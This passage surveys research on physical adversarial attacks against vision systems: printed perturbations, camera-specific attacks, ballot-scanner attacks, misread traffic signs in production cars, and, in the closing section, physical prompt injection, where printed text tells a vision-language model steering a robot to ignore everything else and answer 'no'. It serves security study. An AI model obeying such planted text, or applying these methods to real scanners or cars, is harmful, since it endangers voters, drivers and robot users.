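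Starting from a pix2pix imitation added another 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Starting from a cycleGAN imitation added only 7, although cycleGAN's imitations were closer to real photographs. The reason the imitations helped is less clear. The perturbation never went through the imitating network, so the attack didn't account for how printing would alter it. Starting from a real photograph worked no better than starting from the imitations. Jan and colleagues suggest that the imitations were easier to attack because they had lost some of the features that identify the object. They did not print the imitations without a perturbation, so the results can't separate this effect from the attack's.

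The printed pictures contained the network's distortions as well as the perturbation, and most people would see changes of 30 steps, so the study is not evidence about faint perturbations. The attack's success rate was 90 percent with a different phone and 97 percent with a laser printer, but it fell to between 35 and 54 percent with three other classifiers. At a 45-degree angle, the attack still produced the chosen label 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for EOT alone.

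Other researchers have modelled only the colours. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) uses a small network that learns how printing and photographing change each digital colour. In its test, the PSNR between stickers and their photographs was 18.3 decibels, a typical error of about 31 steps. Such a model can correct a colour shift, but it can't represent blur because it treats each pixel separately. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that printed patches looked different from their digital files even with an industrial printer costing about $35,000, and concludes that attackers have to optimise patches in the physical world.

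### Attacks tuned to one camera

Inside a camera, a processing chip turns the raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Its maker usually keeps the method secret, so an attacker can measure the chip's output but can't compute a gradient through it. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained a network to imitate each chip and computed the gradient through that network instead.

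Even when an imitation of the chip produced pictures that looked right, its gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. Phan and colleagues therefore attacked the imitation, ran the attacked pictures through the real chip, and retrained the imitation on the results. This made the imitation accurate for the small changes that an attack makes to those particular pictures, and the attack succeeded more often.

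The researchers tested two commercial chips and two simple software pipelines, all feeding the same type of classifier. They photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, then added the perturbations digitally to the raw data. This tests whether a perturbation survives processing, but leaves out the scene, the lens and the sensor. The perturbation limit was 2,000 raw units. If those units ran from 0 to 65,535, as 16-bit data do, that is about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale before any tone adjustment.

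The attack produced the chosen label for 93.5 to 98.2 percent of the pictures on the pipeline it was computed for, but it usually failed on the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, only 15 to 40 percent of the pictures got any wrong label. The exception was a transfer from one simple software pipeline to the other. Phan and colleagues then changed the attack to reduce its effect on the other pipelines' results. It still worked on more than 92 percent of pictures with the intended pipeline, but on at most 4.8 percent with the others.

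Phan and colleagues also attacked a lens by displaying the altered pictures on the monitor and photographing them with a camera on a tripod, so this time the perturbation had to pass through the optics. The attack produced the chosen label about 90 percent of the time with the intended lens, but misled the same system less than 10 percent of the time with a different lens. They think the perturbations exploited the range of detail that each lens transmits best. They set ε at 0.08, probably on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 20 steps. They say it had to be larger to make up for losses during capture. Using prints would probably have been harder, because a monitor avoids halftoning and ink.

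A perturbation tuned to a known camera can therefore be very effective, but it may lose most of its effect on a different one. Jan and colleagues, who also allowed larger perturbations, made prints that survived a change of phone much better, perhaps because EOT produced patterns that did not depend on one phone's processing.

### Readable codes in printed photographs

A message hidden in a printed photograph faces the same obstacles as an adversarial perturbation. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained two networks together, an encoder that hides 100 bits in a picture of 400 by 400 pixels and a decoder that reads them from a photograph of the print. During training, a simulated camera between the two networks tilted the picture, blurred it, shifted its colours, compressed it, and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 51 steps, more than ten times that of a small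 sensor in a dim room. Tancik and colleagues found changes of perspective the most troublesome distortion in training and had to introduce them the most slowly.

They then printed or displayed 105 coded pictures in six ways and photographed each with three cameras, giving 1,890 photographs. The decoder read 98.7 percent of the bits correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Conditions were favourable, with a darkroom, a tripod and cropping by hand, but the system also read codes in handheld videos taken indoors and outdoors. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) argues that the simulated camera was too simple for varied lighting and shadows, and reports better results in many scenes after replacing it with 3D rendering.

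Tancik and colleagues say that StegaStamp's codes are nearly invisible. If so, a near-invisible signal can carry far more information through a printer and a camera than an attacker needs, since choosing one of 1,000 labels takes only about 10 bits. But they trained the decoder to respond to the encoder's patterns. A victim's classifier has no such training, so an attacker has to find patterns that both survive the camera and push the classifier towards an error. StegaStamp therefore shows that a faint pattern can survive a camera, but not that a faint attack will work.

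### The real pipeline in place of a simulation

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, stopped imitating the printer and the phone and used the real ones at every step of the attack (2024). Let x be the original picture, δ the perturbation, f the classifier, and d everything that happens between the file and the cropped photograph. The classifier receives d(x + δ), and the attacker can measure this by printing and photographing. What the attacker lacks is the gradient of d, because nobody can differentiate a sheet of paper. The straight-through estimator (STE) gets round this by writing the same quantity in another way:

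f(d(x + δ)) = f( x + δ + sg[ d(x + δ) − (x + δ) ] )

Here sg, for "stop gradient", makes the software treat the expression in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. The two copies of x + δ cancel numerically and leave the real photograph, so the classifier's error is exact. The gradient is computed as if the pipeline only added a fixed picture, so raising a value in the file by one step counts as raising the matching value in the photograph by one step.

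The attacker gives the photograph to the network, computes how the loss would change with each pixel of the photograph, and uses the result to adjust the pixels of the original file. An ordinary attack does this calculation on the digital picture instead, where the network may respond quite differently. Other researchers had already used the straight-through estimator (STE), under the name BPDA, to break defences that filter image files.

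The straight-through estimator (STE) gets the size of the gradient wrong, but the fast and iterative methods use only the gradient's sign. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each step that a pixel of the photograph brightens, and the pipeline passes on 60 percent of any change in the file. The true gradient for the file is then 0.3, while STE gives 0.5. Both are positive, so an attack using either value raises the file's pixel by the same amount.

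Xu and colleagues write that the sign is "always accurate", but this holds only if each value in the file affects just the matching value in the photograph. Blur breaks this condition. With the blur described in the first section, a pixel keeps half its light and spreads a quarter to each neighbour. If the gradients at three neighbouring pixels of the photograph are −3, +1 and −1, the true gradient for the middle pixel of the file is −0.75 + 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.5. STE uses +1 and moves the pixel the wrong way. Such errors should be most common where the gradient alternates from pixel to pixel, and a camera weakens those fine patterns anyway. Each new photograph also shows what reached the network, so the attack can correct some of its mistakes in the next round.

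A crop that is off by a pixel causes the same kind of error, because the directions then apply to the wrong pixels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their crops left white edges around the pictures.

### Six pictures, 113 printouts

Xu and colleagues used a set-up similar to the one in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They put six ImageNet pictures on a sheet with markers, printed it on an office colour laser printer, and photographed it with a handheld iPhone 13 Pro. Software found the markers, straightened the photograph and cut out the pictures, which ResNet-50 then classified. The program used the model's gradients to move every pixel value in the files by one step, clipped any change larger than ε, and produced the next sheet to print.

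The iterative attack started from a random perturbation and repeated this 12 times. The experiment took 113 printouts and 113 photographs, covering runs with and without STE at four values of ε, the fast method, and a clean sheet. The table shows how many of the six pictures the network still classified correctly. The network got five of the six clean pictures right, both as files and as photographs.

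| Method | ε | Files, without STE | Photographs, without STE | Files, with STE | Photographs, with STE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Iterative | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Iterative | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Iterative | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Iterative | 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At ε = 4, photographing the pictures undid the ordinary iterative attack on three of them but did not undo the attack with STE on any. The perturbations made with STE worked better in photographs than in the digital files. With the iterative method at ε = 2, the network classified five of the altered files correctly but only two of the photographs. Someone who checked the file before printing it could therefore miss the attack.

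The small sample limits what these results can show. The network originally got five pictures right and got all five wrong at ε = 4, but this would happen one time in 20 even if its true accuracy under attack were 45 percent. The comparison with clean prints is still fairly convincing, because all five changes went from right to wrong, which would happen one time in 32 if each change were equally likely to go either way. The evidence that STE beats the ordinary attack is weaker, because it rests on three pictures at ε = 4, and three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Larger values of ε gave similar results, but on the same six pictures, so they add less evidence than they seem to.

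At ε = 2, the only level in the experiment that most viewers would miss even on a screen, STE improved the iterative attack by one picture and did not improve the fast attack. Two of the six pictures survived the stronger attack. Xu and colleagues expect a better optimiser to do more, which is plausible, since they used a basic attack with only 12 steps. The loss curves are another reason to think so, because STE raised the network's error in photographs well above the ordinary attack's level but left it far below the error in the attacked files.

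The experiment took only one photograph of each printout, so it doesn't measure how reliably a finished print fools the network. The network might have labelled a second photograph, taken from slightly further away, differently. All the views were close and nearly head-on, with markers to line up the pixels, and the attack used one printer and one phone. Xu and colleagues also aimed to cause any wrong label, which is easier than causing a particular one, as Jan and colleagues tried to do.

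The attacker also needs the network's parameters and a pipeline like the target's. An attacker targeting a phone app can buy the same phone, but one targeting a camera over a road would need a similar camera at a similar distance, and would have to print and photograph the object a dozen times. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that using the wrong processing chip could make the perturbation much less effective, although nobody has tested that for perturbations made with STE.

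Xu and colleagues propose combining STE with EOT so that the perturbations withstand changes in the surroundings. One way would be to photograph each printout from many positions, align the photographs, and average the gradients before printing again. With 30 photographs per round, 12 rounds would take 360 photographs but no additional prints. The results with EOT suggest that the perturbation would then have to be stronger. The main open question for faint attacks on moving cameras is how much stronger. Neither a test of the combination nor an independent replication of the printed experiment seems to have been published.

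### Whether people would see the changes

Xu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible at every ε up to 16, but they didn't test this on people. The viewing tests described earlier suggest that on a screen ε = 4 is borderline and 8 is visible, though an office printer's halftone dots probably hide part of the pattern. The claim is therefore defensible at ε = 4 but doubtful at 16. A proper test would ask people to sort clean prints from altered ones at a normal viewing distance.

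Papers on hard-to-notice attacks often include little or no physical testing. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) measures visibility with a range of image-quality scores, acknowledges that none matches human perception perfectly, and leaves physical attacks to future work. *IAP* (2025) presents a method for making patches hard to notice and includes a printed test with 25 pictures, five for each of five kinds of object. Its patches caused an error in 70 percent of cases on average, a promising result from a small sample.

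### A faint poster in a driving simulator

Xu and colleagues also tried to disrupt an object detector with a faint perturbation confined to one rectangular surface in a street. They ran this experiment entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator, without a printer, lens or real sensor. CARLA's graphics engine, which calculates lighting, shadows and materials but doesn't supply gradients, replaced the printer and phone used earlier.

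A poster in a street appears tilted and small, so its pixels don't match the camera's pixels one to one. For the gradient, Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed addition with a simple program r that only stretches the poster into its place in the picture:

r(x + δ) + sg[ c(x + δ) − r(x + δ) ]

Here c is the simulator's full picture of the scene. The expression's value again equals what the camera would record, and its gradient comes from r, which captures where each part of the poster appears but leaves out the lighting.

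The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained to find vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA. The poster showed a painting of a city, which the attack altered by at most ε. The table gives the detector's average precision over 20 scenes.

| Poster | Limit on changes | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered painting | – | 43.29% |
| Altered with STE | ε = 2 | 33.20% |
| Altered with STE | ε = 4 | 17.12% |
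| Altered with STE | ε = 8 | 4.22% |
| Altered without STE | None | 38.73% |
| Altered with STE | None | 0.00% |

A poster with changes of at most 2 steps did more harm than one made with unlimited changes but without accounting for the simulator's lighting. In this setting, knowing exactly what the camera would record mattered more than being free to use a strong pattern. At ε = 8, the detector's false detections rose from 15 to 110 and its missed objects from 306 to 436. Even without a poster, the detector missed about 300 objects in the same scenes, so it was already weak.

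These figures are best read as the upper end of what a real poster could do. The posters were optimised and tested in the same 20 views, which the simulator renders identically every time. A real attacker would face printing errors, changing light and a camera that never returns to exactly the same place. The attacks with a limit on changes ran for 200 rounds, so repeating one with a real poster would take about 200 prints, compared with 13 in the experiment that used paper prints.

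### Ballots in a scanner

A ballot scanner removes most of the variation in viewing conditions that protects a camera on the road. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls the company that prints the ballots. The attacker wants a "bubble", the small oval that a voter fills in, to look empty to the voter while the machine reads it as marked. The researchers trained six classifiers for the study and knew of no real voting machine that uses any of them.

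The attacks were white-box, which Mahmood and colleagues consider realistic because the newest US federal guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. Their first attacks on the image files failed because of a numerical problem, not because the classifiers were robust. Some classifiers were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. Using the difference between the classifier's two raw scores as the loss solved the problem.

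For the physical test, they printed sheets of the altered bubbles on a monochrome laser printer at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned them at 200. The exact six-to-one ratio avoids resampling by a fraction of a pixel. Software aligned each scan, corrected its tones and cut out the bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. Printing made the bubbles darker and noisier, and the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered bubbles fell below 90 percent. The researchers therefore added a network to clean up the scans, which restored the accuracy of all the classifiers except the simplest.

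The attack did not account for the printer, the scanner or the cleaning network. The table shows the share of 500 empty bubbles that each classifier classified as marked after printing and scanning. In the digital files, before printing, all six classifiers got every bubble wrong at ε = 16.

| Classifier | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear classifier) | 15.2% | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
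| CaiT (a vision transformer) | 0% | 2.6% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Twins (a vision transformer) | 0% | 15.8% | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN (three convolutional layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perturbation clearly survived on the SVM and CaiT, where the errors grew with ε. The linear argument predicts the SVM's failure. Twins misread 78 to 82 of the 500 bubbles at every ε from 4 to 64. Because its errors didn't grow when the perturbation became 16 times stronger, they may have come from something else in the printing or scanning. Something else may also have affected the SVM's results, since it misread 15.2 percent of the clean prints but only 1.6 percent at ε = 4.

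A classifier's resistance to the attack in the file did not predict its resistance to the print. ResNet-20 misread every altered file even at ε = 4, but it misread very few of the prints. The physical attacks were ineffective against versions of the classifiers trained only on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles, but those versions were much less accurate on faint or partial marks, which a real machine has to handle.

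Fixed geometry helps a faint attack. The scanner captures every ballot at the same size, from the same angle and under its own lamp, so the perturbation doesn't have to work across a range of views. All the empty bubbles are meant to look alike, so one successful design can go on every ballot. The scanner also picks up finer detail than the voter can. At 200 pixels per inch, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 27 cycles per degree for someone reading at 40 centimetres, close to the limit of human eyesight, while the scanner records each pixel. On a road the reverse is often true, because the camera may resolve less of a distant sign than a person standing beside it.

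Printing still sets a lower limit on the perturbation. Each pixel of the scan covers 6 by 6 printer dots. A grey 16 steps darker than white paper needs about two black dots out of 36. A grey 4 steps darker needs about half a dot, which the printer can produce only by putting a dot in some pixels and not others. This may be why so few perturbations survived at the smallest values of ε. Mahmood and colleagues judged ε = 16 imperceptible in print, but they did not test this with voters. An empty bubble is mostly plain white paper, where a pattern is hard to hide.

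Even a low success rate could matter in a close election. Suppose 12 percent of voters leave a contest blank, 45 percent choose one candidate and 43 percent choose the other. (Mahmood and colleagues work through the same case with 41.5 and 39.5 percent, but with the blank ballots those figures total only 93.) Every ballot carries an altered bubble for the candidate who is behind, and the machine reads one in ten of these bubbles as marked. That candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots and reaches 44.2 percent. The machine also detects two votes on one in ten of the leader's ballots and returns them to the voters. If 30 percent of those voters submit their ballots anyway, the leader drops 1.35 points to 43.65 percent and loses. Poll workers might well notice that the machines had returned about 4.5 percent of all ballots, and an audit comparing the paper ballots with the count could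 reveal the error.

The zeros for VGG-16 and SimpleCNN don't prove that those classifiers are safe, because the attacker in this study computed the perturbation once and never looked at a scan. STE would suit a scanner better than a phone, since the alignment hardly changes between sheets and a document feeder can process them quickly. An attacker could also include the cleaning network in the gradient calculation, which Mahmood and colleagues suggest as a next step.

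## From a fooled model to a fooled system, 2019 to 2026

A ballot scanner records its classifier's output directly as a vote, but a car has several steps between recognising a sign and braking for it. The detector searches every frame, perhaps 20 times a second, and a tracker links detections that seem to belong to the same object. The tracker usually waits for a few detections before it accepts a new object, and it keeps a known object for a short time after the detector loses it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts that time at three seconds or less. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 42 metres in three seconds, so if the detector briefly recognises a sign from 40 metres away, the tracker could keep the sign until the car reaches it.

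Some cars also compare the camera's reading with a map. The map can supply a speed limit that the camera missed, but it won't include a new temporary sign. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect an object at the roadside, although radar can't read it. A planning program then decides whether to slow down. Many cars don't have this step for signs. They only show a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver does the braking. Any of these steps may correct an error, but some can also make it last longer.

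### Ten frames are not ten independent readings

The simplest correction is a majority vote over recent frames, which the Illinois group expected in 2017 to protect cars. Suppose a car votes over ten frames, so that at least six must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. If each frame is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong vote is

Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10−k)

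where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten.

| Chance of an error in one frame | Chance of a wrong vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 97% |

An attack that works in 30 percent of frames may be more than the minor nuisance these figures suggest, because a network that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The printed pattern and the network are the same in every frame. At 50 kilometres per hour and 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.7 metres between frames, so a sign 30 metres away appears to grow by only about 2 percent. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but it has little influence on whether a strong attack works.

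In the extreme case, an attack might work in every frame on 30 percent of approaches, say when the sun is behind the car, and in no frame on the rest. The error rate per frame is still 30 percent, but the vote is now wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 4.7. For cases in between, statisticians use the correlation ρ between errors in different frames. When it is the same for every pair, averaging n frames reduces random variation only as much as averaging

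n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames would. With ρ = 0.5, ten frames are worth 1.8.

Athalye found that a zoom of 0.2 percent could undo an ordinary attack, and an approaching sign grows by more than that between frames. A fragile perturbation may therefore cause scattered errors, and a vote across frames would remove most of them. The attacks that matter to a car are built to withstand changes of view, and their errors come in long runs.

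The success of a visible printed patch can depend heavily on the camera's position. *AdvScene* compares photographs from seven real scenes, in which the patches produced the attacker's label 45 percent of the time overall. The rate was 63 percent from less than a metre away and within 15 degrees of head-on, but 0.2 percent from the same distance at more than 45 degrees to the side. Beyond 3 metres it was between 20 and 25 percent. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a moving camera, because the patch would usually work along one part of the camera's path and hardly ever along another.

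In the same study, a simple simulation that pasted a digitally tilted patch into a picture predicted 60 percent success for the close, oblique views in which the real patches almost never worked. Geometry was a much greater obstacle than noise for these patches. In reconstructed scenes, patches optimised to withstand only blur, noise and JPEG compression had almost no success at most distances and angles. Patches optimised for changes in position, size and perspective did nearly as well as those optimised for everything, at least across viewing angles.

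### Printed signs in front of production cars

In 2019, researchers began testing cars already on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which looked for security flaws in a Tesla. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing a noise pattern on a screen in front of the car. It also found that the car might miss a heavily blurred lane marking, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving. A driver could see the screen, the blurred marking and the stickers, though a few stickers on a road might not seem important.

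Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tried to make an unnamed production car misread speed limit signs. They had no access to the car's software, so they computed the perturbations on their own classifier, using EOT with a fresh set of random views at every step. They also penalised colour in the perturbation, because a coloured mark on a black and white sign looks like tampering, while a grey one can pass for dirt or sun damage.

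The researchers expected fewer than 5 percent of the signs to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to the side. They ran the photographs through a second classifier, which they had not used in the attack, and counted only views in which it classified the clean sign correctly. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90 percent of those views, and the researchers chose the final set from these by eye.

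Morgulis and colleagues put the printed signs around a test track and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. About 40 percent of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. Some made it read the speed limit they had chosen. Others made it freeze for about a minute, which they had not expected but counted as a success.

The 40 percent figure applies to signs that had already passed a demanding test, so a randomly chosen adversarial sign would probably succeed much less often. The perturbations were also visible, and Morgulis and colleagues report that a sign needed "relatively aggressive perturbations" to survive resizing and printing. Their signs are evidence that a change resembling wear can fool a commercial product, but not that a faint change can. They recorded the sign reader's output and give no results for the car's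 speed or braking.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They withheld the cars' names but say the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They used three published methods: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and two from 2019 and 2022 that they call SIB and FTE. All three produce plainly visible stickers, which had already worked on models other than the ones used to compute them.

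For each method they computed one pattern on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. They drove each car towards the sign three times in bright sun on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it.

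The cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between research models. FTE had fooled one unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it fooled none of these four.

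Three runs are too few to rule out a moderately successful attack, since one that works half the time fails all three runs one time in eight. But every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, which is further evidence that errors from a fixed pattern are not independent. If each run independently had a 6.7 percent chance of success, about one combination in 3,400 would succeed in all three runs, but 2 of the 30 did.

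The results from Morgulis and colleagues at Harman differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to misread a sign and counted an ignored sign as a failure, while Wang and colleagues counted it as a success. Wang and colleagues also didn't select their patterns by trying them on a second model first. Both groups worked on closed sites, so their results show what an attacker could do to a car, not whether anyone has tried it on a public road.

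### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that something in the cars was correcting the detector's errors. To test this, they parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, and cleared it only when they passed the spot. These cars store the sign with its position and keep it much longer than an ordinary tracker does.

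This makes a sign hard to hide. Let d be the distance at which the car would first detect a clean sign, v its speed, and t the time for which the car must see the sign to memorise it. The car then gets about m = d/(vt) chances. If the attack works with probability f₁ in the first of these stretches, f₂ in the second and so on, the sign stays hidden only if the attack works in all of them:

P(hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

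An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once:

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

With five chances and an 80 percent success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds 33 percent of the time and a false sign appears 99.97 percent of the time. With a 10 percent success rate, hiding is practically impossible, but a false sign still appears 41 percent of the time. An attack using a faint perturbation would probably be weak, but the car's memory helps it if it can produce a false reading that lasts long enough to be stored.

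Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to white-box attacks on research detectors, using printed patterns measured outdoors over the last 30 metres before a stop sign. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and values of t up to one second.

| Attack | Success per frame, average | Success per frame, worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
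| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

For SIB, they also estimated that a false sign would end up in memory 88 percent of the time when the attacker knew the detector and 64 percent when the pattern had to transfer to other detectors. The corresponding estimates for hiding were 45 and 12 percent. All of these figures were calculated from research models. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding, so the 64 percent is not a success rate against a product.

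The formulas multiply the chances for each stretch, which assumes that the stretches are independent, an assumption that also fails for a vote over frames. If RP2's six stretches were independent and the car could memorise the sign in any one of them, the sign would stay hidden 0.7 percent of the time. If a common cause such as the day's light decided the outcome in every stretch, the figure could be as high as 10 percent, the attack's lowest success rate in any stretch. For false signs, dependence would lower the chance of success, moving the 41 percent in the example towards 10 percent.

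Wang and colleagues count an attack on a stop sign as failed if the car displays the sign at any point before passing it. This rule also understates the danger. RP2 hid the sign in at least 99.9 percent of frames between 20 and 30 metres away, but in only 10 percent between 5 and 10 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour needs roughly 23 metres to stop, so a driver who relied on the display would get the warning too late.

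Memory also doesn't explain the results on the four cars as well as Wang and colleagues suggest. The only car that the attacks fooled had a memory for signs, and the only car without one resisted all six patterns. The attacks are at least as likely to have failed because they transferred poorly from the research models to the cars' own software. The low speed may have helped the cars too. They drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so the last 30 metres took 13 seconds instead of about 2 at 30 miles per hour, which gave the sign readers many more chances to detect the sign.

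### From a missed sign to a collision

A sign the car never detects does harm only if the car then does something dangerous. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposes judging attacks by outcomes such as collision rates. It examines three object-hiding attacks on four detectors and includes the tracking, planning and control that follow detection. Unlike in a recorded video, the car's actions change what its camera captures next. A car that starts to brake approaches the sign more slowly, so it gets more frames at each distance and more chances to confirm or lose the sign.

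The study identifies limitations that keep earlier attacks from strongly affecting the whole driving system, and proposes SysAdv, an attack designed with that system in mind. An attacker who plans for the tracker and the car's speed should therefore do better than one who only maximises the number of frames the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues list SysAdv among attacks that use stickers or posters, so it too is evidence about visible patterns.

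### Cameras combined with radar

A pattern printed on a surface has no effect on radar, but whether adding radar protects a camera-based system depends on how the software combines the two sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published models that use both, on driving recordings from nuScenes. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. Each test disturbed either the camera pictures or the radar data, but not both.

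The camera attacks were several kinds of blur and a distortion like that of an extra lens. The radar attacks changed the measured distances, removed points or added false ones. The table shows how much the results of four of the models changed from their undisturbed results, measured by average precision for the detectors and average error for the distance models.

| Model | Task | Mildest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
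|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

There is no common scale for blur and missing radar points, so the table can't prove that cameras are the weaker sensor in general. But losing 70 percent of the radar data, a severe fault, made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models rely mainly on the camera. The detectors typically find possible objects in the picture first and then keep only the radar points that match. This filters out false radar points, but it probably also prevents correct ones from revealing an object the camera missed.

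The blur is obvious in the pictures, though a bystander might see nothing. Zhou and colleagues modelled some of it on an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. They did all of this in software, on recorded pictures, and blur is not directed at a particular wrong answer as an adversarial perturbation is. The study is therefore not evidence that a faint print would fool these models, but it does weaken the assumption that radar would protect a car if such a print fooled its camera. Radar could not help with a speed limit sign in any case, because the number is only ink on a flat surface.

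A fixed traffic camera may have no second sensor. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a camera that looks down on a street, where every later count and alert depends on what the detector finds. The attacker puts a printed patch, smoothed to survive the camera's low resolution, on a car's roof, where anyone looking from above can see it. To defend against this, the researchers black out everything outside the labelled cars and cover parts of the cars with random patches during part of the detector's training.

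They report that the detector's confidence under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.32 higher with this defence than with others, and that tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. Random patches, unlike the random noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' training test, may help because a roof patch also hides part of the car, and a detector can learn to manage without the hidden part. If so, the defence would not work against a faint perturbation spread across the whole car.

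### Robots steered by models that can read

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and replies in words. Some robots use one to decide what to do next. The model may treat text in the picture as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this with printed text on everyday objects such as a paper bag, a book and a poster.

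Their attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the robot to do and can't query it. The attacker knows the robot's name, Nova, which helps because the models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by name. A language model wrote 100 candidate instructions, for example telling Nova to ignore everything else and answer "no". The researchers pasted each into pictures at random sizes and angles and kept the one that a freely available model read most accurately. They then used another model, CLIP, to estimate which part of the scene would get the most attention, and placed the object there.

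In the physical tests, a small wheeled vehicle sent its camera pictures to a server, where a vision-language model chose actions such as stopping, turning or moving forward. The attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time, depending on which of six models was in control. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's reply contained the word the attacker wanted, which is a looser test than whether the vehicle did something harmful.

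They also varied the conditions and asked ten volunteers to rate how legible the text was in the camera's pictures, from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Success, lowest to highest of six models | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% | 5 |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% | 4 |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% | 2 |
| 45 degrees to the side | 53–82% | 4 |
| 60 degrees to the side | 3–31% | 3 |
| Moderate blur from a brick or stone surface | 64–82% | 4 |
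| Strong blur from rough grass | 25–55% | 2 |
| Night | 55–97% | 3 |

The attack was highly robust to changes of viewpoint, as Ling and colleagues say, up to 45 degrees but not at 60. Five metres is also a short distance, but larger letters would work from further away, and a vehicle driving towards the text soon gets close enough to read it. Blur from the vehicle's movement weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

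This attack uses text that people can see. It worked best when people rated the text as perfectly legible and lost most of its effect at 5 metres, where they could barely read it. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or control over individual pixel values, and people will overlook the text only if it looks as if it belongs in the scene. The high success rates therefore aren't evidence that a faint printed pattern could steer the same robot.

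The models were also old for a 2026 study, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024. Newer models may be better at ignoring instructions that don't come from the user, but they may also read small or tilted text better, which would extend the attack's range. In simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the attack's instructions least often, 16 to 35 percent of the time. Ling and colleagues think it may simply have been worse at reading text in pictures.

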